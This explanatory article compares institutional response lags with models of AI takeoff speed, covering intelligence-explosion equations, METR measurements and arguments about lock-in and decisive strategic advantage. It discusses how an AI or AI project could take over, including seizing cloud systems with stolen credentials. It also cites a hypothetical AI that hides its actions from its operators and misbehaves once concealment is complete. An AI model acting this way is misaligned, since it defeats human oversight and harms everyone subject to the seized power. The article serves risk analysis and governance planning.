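# Recognition Lag and the Speed of AI Takeoff

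## What recognition lag and takeoff speed measure

Recognition lag is the time between the first signal that could reveal a threat and when those able to act accept that the threat is real. The term comes from economics, where it covers the months after a recession has begun but before anyone in government knows it. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is the calendar time this rise takes.

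Recognition lag and takeoff speed both affect whether others could stop an AI system, or the people controlling one, from gaining an irreversible lead. Opponents might prevent this by combining early enough, much as states have combined against would-be conquerors. But governments and companies need time to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out, and the response then needs time to work. If all that takes three years and the lead becomes permanent in one, it hardly matters how strong the coalition would have been. If the lead takes ten years to become permanent, slow institutions may be good enough.

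### The stages of a response

The division of delay into stages goes back to the economist Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which argued for a tax and benefit system that would steady the economy automatically. When unemployment rises, benefit payments go up and tax receipts fall, and the resulting deficit supports spending without anyone having to vote for it. The alternative was discretion, in which officials study the economy and choose a remedy. Friedman suspected that discretion would usually come too late. He explained this by splitting the total delay into the time from the need for action to the recognition of that need, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings paper that appraised the case against active policy, quoted this split word for word.

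Friedman noticed that the time from recognition to action contains two different delays, one for deciding what to do and one for carrying it out. A government can avoid the first by settling in advance which taxes it will change in a slump, but it still has to inform taxpayers and collectors, print new forms and let firms adjust their procedures. Textbooks now separate the two. OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* has a legislative lag for passing the bill and an implementation lag for getting the money to agencies and starting the projects. Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* adds an impact lag at the end.

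That makes four stages. A leaking roof on a block of flats has all of them:

- Recognition lag runs from the first signal that could reveal a threat to its acceptance as a threat by those able to act. A brown stain appears on a top-floor ceiling in March, and the owners blame condensation until May.
- Decision lag runs from recognition to an authorized response, such as an enacted law or a signed agreement. The owners collect quotes, argue about who pays, and vote for the repair in August.
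- Implementation lag runs from the authorized response to the point where someone has carried it out. The roofer has a waiting list and finishes in October.
- Effect lag runs from there until the threat itself changes. The ceiling is dry in November.

Response time is the total length of the four stages, which is eight months in this example. This assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Owners who book the roofer before the vote will take slightly less time.

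A correct warning from a scientist is a signal, and recognition comes only when a government or some other body with the power to act believes it. The tenant under the stain may have known in March that the roof was leaking, but she can't commission a repair, so her knowing doesn't end the lag. Recognition lag also has a slightly different starting point from Friedman's lag, because it starts with the first thing that anybody could have seen, the stain, rather than when action becomes necessary, which for the roof could be the day the tile cracked.

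Some of Friedman's other remarks also apply to AI. He noted that automatic reactions have no recognition lag. A prearranged trigger uses this property. It is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts an already authorized response, such as the heat that sets off a fire sprinkler. Friedman also pointed out that a discretionary policy could have a negative recognition lag if officials forecast the trouble and acted before it arrived, though he thought the record of economic forecasters made this unreliable.

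Friedman also suspected that measures which are quick to take are slow to work. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, but the purchases probably take the longest to affect the economy. Public works take a long time to start but then employ people almost at once. Friedman called much of this analysis "highly conjectural", and he had no good data on the length of the effects. Still, it is a reason not to judge a response by how quickly it is announced. A late stimulus can also do harm, because if it arrives when the recovery is already under way, it makes the next swing bigger.

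### Takeoff and its speed

The usual vocabulary for takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", which is what a representative adult can do with the information and tools available in a developed country. Bostrom fixes this baseline at its 2014 level so that it doesn't rise as people get better tools. Later the machine matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Takeoff is complete when the machine vastly exceeds that ability, a level Bostrom calls strong superintelligence.

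During a takeoff, an AI system may reach a crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. This is the idea behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff could be fast, but the definition of takeoff doesn't require one.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long the rise takes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He measures these durations from the onset of the takeoff, so someone can believe that human-level AI is fifty years away and also that the takeoff, once it starts, will be over in a week.

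Other writers use the same words for different durations. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a piece for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call takeoffs of eight months and five years both moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. A machine could plausibly reach strong superintelligence well before the economy had reorganized around it. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may therefore agree on every date, so it is safer to give the duration and name the events that mark its start and end.

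The onset is also hard to date. Bostrom draws ability as a single curve crossing a single threshold, which he presents as a simplification. A system that beats specialists at mathematics but fails at some ordinary office task has no clear date on which it became human-level.

Researchers often report AI progress as a doubling time, the time in which a stated measure of capability or efficiency doubles. Calculating the length of a takeoff also requires the number of doublings between human level and the end of the takeoff. If a measure doubles every four months, a takeoff of five doublings (a factor of 32) lasts 20 months, and one of 15 doublings lasts five years. These figures assume that the doubling time stays constant, but it may change during the takeoff.

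### Lock-in and the window

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. Whether a technology provides one depends on the circumstances. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI system that could wreck civilization, and perhaps itself, might still be unable to rule it.

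In international relations, balancing means combining or arming against an actor to stop it from becoming dominant. Lock-in is the point after which no coalition that could actually form would be able to reverse the leading actor's advantage. Suppose the world's governments could still shut a system down, but only by acting together, and half of them won't join because they depend on it. The system has no decisive strategic advantage, because the governments together could beat it, but lock-in has happened because they won't unite. So lock-in can come earlier than a decisive strategic advantage, and how much earlier depends on politics as well as on the system's capabilities.

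The window is the time between the first recognizable signal and lock-in. A response works only if

recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag + effect lag < window.

It is tempting to put the length of the takeoff on the right-hand side, and this would be a mistake. The takeoff runs from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. The window has a different start and a different end, and the two are related like this:

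window = length of takeoff + warning before onset + time from the end of the takeoff to lock-in.

Either of the last two terms can be negative. Warning is positive when signals arrive before the takeoff, for instance when weaker systems misbehave in a telling way. Bostrom allows for this even with a fast takeoff, since an outsider who believed a project was close to success might intervene before the onset. Warning is negative when the developers keep the early part of the takeoff secret, which Bostrom thinks possible in a moderate takeoff.

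At the other end, lock-in may come late. A system could be far more intelligent than humanity and still depend on power stations and chip factories that other people control, which would leave a coalition some time. Lock-in may also come early if a system only moderately more capable than people gains control of the decisive weapons or makes itself indispensable.

A fast takeoff can leave more time to respond than a slow one. If a takeoff lasts one year, with clear signals four years before it starts and lock-in two months before it ends, the response window is 12 + 48 − 2 = 58 months. If a takeoff lasts ten years but stays hidden for the first eight, with lock-in a year before it ends, the window is 120 − 96 − 12 = 12 months, about a fifth as long. Takeoff speed affects the window, but an argument from speed to safety must also account for when signals appear and when lock-in occurs.

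### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a group of governments needs 6 months to recognize a dangerous AI system, 15 months to agree on a response, 12 months to carry it out and 3 months to see it take effect. The response time is 36 months. If the governments could finish the decision and the implementation before any signal appeared, say by passing a law, hiring inspectors and installing equipment, only recognition and effect would remain, and the response time would fall to 9 months.

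| Window | Ordinary response (36 months) | Decision and implementation completed beforehand (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | In time, with 24 months to spare | In time, with 51 months to spare |
| 18 months | 18 months too late | In time, with 9 months to spare |
| 1 month | 35 months too late | 8 months too late |

In the 18-month row, preparation determines whether the governments respond in time. As long as recognition takes six months, they have to finish both the decision and the implementation beforehand. If they have only agreed on the response in advance, they still need 6 + 12 + 3 = 21 months and miss the window by three months. This is Friedman's point about the tax forms.

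A prearranged trigger that fired at the first signal would change this by removing the recognition lag. A response already authorized but not yet carried out would then take 12 + 3 = 15 months, which fits. Even a perfect trigger, with everything in place, would not make a response fit the 1-month window, because the effect lag alone is three months. To work in that window, a measure would have to be in operation before the first signal.

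The table treats the length of the window as known, but in practice the date of lock-in is uncertain, and the average length can be misleading. If the window is equally likely to be 60 months or 18, its average is 39 months, which is longer than the ordinary response time of 36, yet the ordinary response fails half the time.

### Two recent formulations

Two papers from 2026 put parts of this comparison into their own terms. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "control lag" that exists when

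τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>.

The left side of the inequality is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems, such as a new model or a connection to new tools. The right side is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. The inequality resembles the window condition with the sign reversed, but its left side measures a different quantity. A company that upgrades its system every two months, under a regulator that needs six months to respond, satisfies the inequality from the start and may continue to do so for years without coming near lock-in. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this, noting that existing restrictions may already cover a change and that the company can postpone deployment until the safeguards are ready. The inequality also has no term for irreversibility, which their paper treats separately.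 It treats response time as a single quantity, so it can't show which part of the delay preparation would remove. The paper gives no durations for either side.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay into three parts. The paper covers robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, and focuses mostly on harm to workers. Observational lag is the time until the deployment of such machines and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until support reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu also asks for a measure of coverage, because regulators may respond promptly to every deployment they can see while most deployments go unreported. A count of months alone would miss this problem. The paper does not compare these lags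 with the speed of a takeoff or of a rival gaining strength. Liu worries about disruption becoming entrenched, but sets no point after which a response is useless.

The two sets of stages also end at different points. Liu counts opening a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. One of the paper's sample triggers would open such a review of a warehouse operator when the operating hours of its autonomous systems rise by more than 20% in a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. (The thresholds are illustrative and have no empirical backing.) The institutional lag would end when the review opened, but most of the decision lag as defined above would remain, because the review wouldn't have authorized anything yet.

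## How long a takeoff could last, by model and by measurement

Nobody has seen a takeoff, so every estimate of its length comes from a model or from extending a trend. The models usually start from the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research. Research speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, and slows down if it doesn't. Either can happen even after AI has replaced every human researcher.

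Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) quantify this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors work at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask what better software alone could do, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately but needs years to get a better chip made in factories.

The AI workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On research tasks of up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens per task. The same chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. Even a tenth of that would be two million, while the leading companies now employ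 thousands.

### A model of the loop

The model has one equation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of AI software, for instance how little computing power it needs for a given result, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a workforce of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every month. At β = 1, the same workforce improves it by a constant amount every month, so the percentage gain shrinks over time.

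Chan and colleagues then assume that AI already does all of the research. Software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Writing E = kA and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = c A<sup>λ−β</sup>, where c = k<sup>λ</sup>.

When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup> and the harder problems divide it by 2<sup>β</sup>. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the "returns to research effort". The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 (so progress is exponential), and falls if r is below 1.

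For the values they average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup> ≈ 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how often software improvements have recently halved the computing power needed for training. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only 16 days. Together, nine doublings take

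4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the software is 512 times better and improves more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The doublings keep getting shorter after that, and even infinitely many of them would take about 19 months (4.5 divided by 0.24). Chan and colleagues don't give this date, but it follows from their figures. Software would have to be infinitely good by then, and they acknowledge that models of this kind break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The model's predictions are therefore least reliable for the last few months before that date.

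The software improves less than fivefold in the first half of the 17 months and more than a hundredfold in the second. A government that spent the first eight months deciding whether anything unusual was happening would have seen very little of the improvement.

### How much the answer depends on r

Small changes in λ and β change the result a lot. In this table, only the values 1.40 and 1.01 come from Chan and colleagues. The others are illustrative, and the first doubling is always set at 4.5 months.

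| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 23% longer | 107 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | the same | 40.5 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.20 | 78% shorter | 6 months |

The data don't rule out any of these rows. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which even fully automated research would slow down over time.

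The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the standard version of the equation, in which λ is at most 1 because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. A confounder that Chan and colleagues discuss may explain the high value. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years as the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines, which would make r too high. Chan and colleagues also note that counting published authors is a poor measure of research labour, which could bias r in either direction, and that most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, which could make r too low.

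Even a correct r would not determine the speed of a takeoff. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, r is still 1.39, but progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, rather than 17. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, at a rate that depends on the difference between them.

These estimates all start from the day when AI does all AI research, which has not happened. They exclude the years of partial automation before that day and any warning those years give. But the model also assumes that the automated workforce starts at today's pace of progress. If millions of AI researchers replaced thousands of human ones overnight, the first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months.

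Software that is 512 times better does not amount to strong superintelligence either. Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and the AI need not become any more intelligent. He considers such a model something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more productive.

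### The time around the loop

In the equation above, every improvement feeds back into research instantly, but real improvements come in steps, because someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability passes every finite level.

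If every loop takes at least a week, about 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite, however large. Capability can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if infinitely many loops finish before then. This is possible if the loops take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, because those times add up to one year. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough, since loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have a total length that grows without limit. If the loops shorten fast enough, capability passes every finite level even if each loop adds the same amount.

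Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software scaffold through which a model uses its tools. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slow loops also make progress.

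By the ninth doubling, the software in the Chan model doubles in 16 days, while large training runs now take three months or more. Both can be true, because developers can improve a model after training it and a single run might bring several doublings, but a fixed loop would still change the result. Suppose that each loop takes three months, that the AI workforce improves only at the end of a loop, and that the first loop brings a 59% gain, which matches today's pace. The percentage gain per loop grows with A<sup>0.39</sup>, as before. The software is then about 350 times better after seven loops and passes 512 times after the eighth, which takes 24 months in total instead of 17. It also no longer becomes infinitely good at a finite date.

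So a floor on the generation time removes the asymptote and adds some months, but it doesn't make the takeoff slow. Ord expects growth to speed up while the loops shorten, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed until the technology nears some ceiling. He also warns that a tenfold speed-up, even without an explosion, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

Ord and Chan use r for different quantities, which can mislead anyone who reads the two papers together. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised, and Chan's is λ/β. With Chan's values both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, Chan's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.2. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so swapping them preserves the direction but gives the wrong speed.

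Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth toward an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Rising growth rates are some evidence of it but not proof, which makes it hard to know when to raise an alarm.

### What could hold the loop back

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a hundred times as many researchers share the same machines, most may end up waiting. Whether they do depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for example through cleverer designs or smaller trial runs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for computing power fairly easily, but if it is below 1, research needs both, and a shortage of computing power holds it back.

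Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in the mix of researchers and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Treating all computing power alike, they found σ = 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if the returns to research are high enough. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which makes the relevant price that of a near-frontier experiment. That price has been rising, and the resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

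The same 27 observations support opposite answers, so the question is open. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

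Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe another way the loop could stall. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that stage to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could improve the other stage too. They also discuss evidence that many algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available, and a takeoff driven by software pauses until somebody builds more data centres.

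Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, which can be checked automatically. Many tasks in AI research can be checked this way too, while biology often depends on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

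*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that searches for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses, including through slow physical tests. More intelligence helps the agent choose what to test, but doesn't shorten the test itself. An agent with perfect choice needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one. Most of that difference comes from the hundredfold gap in test time that Luuk chose, so the simulation doesn't show how long real laboratories would take. It does show that a large advantage over humans is compatible with slow progress. With slow physical tests, the superintelligent agent still had to wait for its results, though it finished almost nine times sooner than a regular agent.

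AI research happens mostly on computers, where Luuk agrees that trial and error can be fast, so slow tests would do little to slow the takeoff itself. They could delay lock-in more if a system needed new weapons or factories to make its lead permanent. A system that could gain control digitally would avoid this delay. Luuk's examples of actions that require no physical step are machine-speed financial transfers and the takeover of cloud systems through stolen credentials.

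### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The Chan model begins at full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask about the loop as it works now, with people still in it. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. In their simplest calibration this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

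return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1.

Each number is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. The return to research is the same quantity as Chan's r, and Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The formula uses the exponential of this score, so each additional point raises capability by the same percentage. They estimate the response of capability to software efficiency at 6.5, based on the past relation between the index and training compute.

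The remaining term, the response of research effort, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies could not show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably lower still. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

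The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty about either number. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. At tenfold, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the reported gain would exceed. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It is reasonable to conclude from these figures that the gain has not yet passed the threshold, but that conclusion is uncertain.

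In the same calibration, a value of 6.5 means that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so nine doublings would add about 40. That would be a very large jump, two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. But nobody knows where strong superintelligence begins on this scale, or whether the scale is still meaningful that high.

### Time horizons and their limits

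The best-known measurement of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, METR's figures doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend holds, AI systems could complete research projects that take people several months by mid-2028.

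This doubling time is for the length of tasks, while the 4.5 months in the Chan model is for the efficiency of software. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

The models have also become too capable for METR's earlier test suite. Its longest tasks took people 16 hours, and METR said that the suite could not measure longer horizons. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and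 says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Four more doublings at that pace would take a little over 14 months and bring the horizon to 16 working weeks.

Progress has been much weaker on work that a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research involves choosing which questions are worth asking as well as answering them. If AI cannot learn to choose well, human judgment could become the bottleneck in the feedback loop.

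Ord has a more basic objection to using time horizons to track an explosion. The horizon resembles a machine's time between failures. It could go to infinity once a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the suite, even if the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. A longer horizon also doesn't mean a shorter generation time, because the horizon measures duration, not speed.

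Data from inside companies suggest slower progress than benchmark trends do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam compared those trends with what OpenAI and Google have reported about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison covers only four months and relies heavily on one company, but it still weakens the case for using a benchmark doubling time to predict when research will be automated.

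### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its own research AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These figures measure who does the work and don't translate directly into speed. If the 26% took no time and the remaining work took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

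Estimates of the actual speed-up rose through the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, gave a figure of 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7.

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days for its September evaluation. Its later review was much closer. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to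 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It credited about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that share.

This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to keep raising it. If AI's help then stopped growing, Anthropic would continue at twice its old speed, with no explosion. But the doubling does mean that the feedback is now large enough to measure, while people still direct most of the research. Staff told METR they used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

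The twofold figure warrants caution. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. The index behind the figure favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

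If the finding is right and extends to software efficiency, it shortens the first doubling in the Chan model, and every other duration in the model shrinks in proportion. Cutting the first doubling from 4.5 months to 2.25 would reduce the time for nine doublings, counted from full automation, from 17 months to under nine, or from 107 months to about 54 in the illustrative case with λ = 0.7. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

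## Arguments over whether a slower takeoff leaves time to respond

In the model above, nine doublings of software efficiency take between six months and nine years, depending on the returns to research. The nine-year takeoff could be much safer because governments can do a lot in that time, but this depends on what people would notice and what the leading AI project could do during those years.

### Preparations made beforehand

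Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff, which he defines as one that is over within days, would leave people too little time to notice the danger, discuss it and agree on a plan. Humanity's fate would then depend on the preparations it had already made. Toward the slower end of this range, he allows for a few simple actions, like opening the briefcase with the nuclear launch codes, but only if someone had planned them in advance. In a takeoff of months or years, people could use existing institutions but would struggle to build new ones. A takeoff of decades would give them time to build new ones too.

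Speed also affects how many projects go through takeoff at the same time. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind the best. In a takeoff lasting a week, the leader would finish before its rival started, while in one lasting ten years, the two would go through nearly all of it together. Bostrom therefore expects a fast takeoff to favour a single dominant project and a slow one to favour several competitors.

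The argument that a fast takeoff leaves too little time to prepare is hard to fault, although clear warning before the onset could still give people years to do so. But the argument doesn't show that a slow takeoff leaves enough time. A slow takeoff would do that only if something happened during it that made people respond.

### Warning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known account of what that something might be in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He measures takeoff by world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval. His argument runs roughly as follows:

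1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build one that is a little worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would already make the economy grow almost as fast, and would give its owner almost as much military power.
3. So incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

If this is right, governments could hardly miss what was happening, and the leader's rivals would have systems nearly as good as its own. Christiano still expected the whole process to take only a few years, which he thought people could easily waste unless they prepared in advance.

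One objection is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no comparable technology, which suggests that a small improvement in a brain can make an enormous difference. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology. Engineers do try to make their systems useful, and the qualities they try to improve tend to improve steadily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading proponent of the fast view, rejects the inference that slightly worse technology has only slightly smaller effects. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet gave the world no useful warning. He also imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to behave because they would catch it misbehaving, but it would lose that reason if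 it could hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore completely change its behaviour.

Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth progress can have sudden effects, though they don't show that AI will work this way. Christiano's expectation of gradual progress seems reasonable for abilities that customers pay for. But customers don't pay for concealment, and Christiano says that features engineers are not aiming at often change quickly. His reasoning therefore suggests that dangerous abilities such as concealment are the most likely to improve suddenly.

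Economic growth may also be a late signal, because slow institutions could delay the warning as well as the response. If regulators and cautious firms take years to adopt each new system, a much stronger one may exist before the weaker one affects growth statistics.

### How long a lead has to be

Christiano's view that rivals would stay close raises the question of how close is close enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, took this up in 2019. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world. He reasoned like this:

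1. On several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years' worth of it takes only 3 to 0.3 years.
3. A leading AI project could plausibly get that far ahead of the next one and stay there.
4. So one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff.

The historical claim rests mainly on weapons. By 1860, one iron-hulled steamship could defeat any of the best fleets of 1850. Kokotajlo, who admits he is not a historian, also guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. A reader objected that the German tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because nobody in 1910 could have supplied enough. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the region's industry.

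Some of the numbers are also generous. In one scenario, Kokotajlo treats a six-month lead as worth 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches 30 years.

Kokotajlo considered whether a coalition could stop the leader by refusing to share its discoveries. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other, whereas an economy depends on millions of transactions. The leader could also keep using whatever the others published. Christiano answered that a secret project that sells nothing has less money for computing power and can't trade its inventions for other people's. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could fund such a project for a few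 years, as Google's parent company did when DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year.

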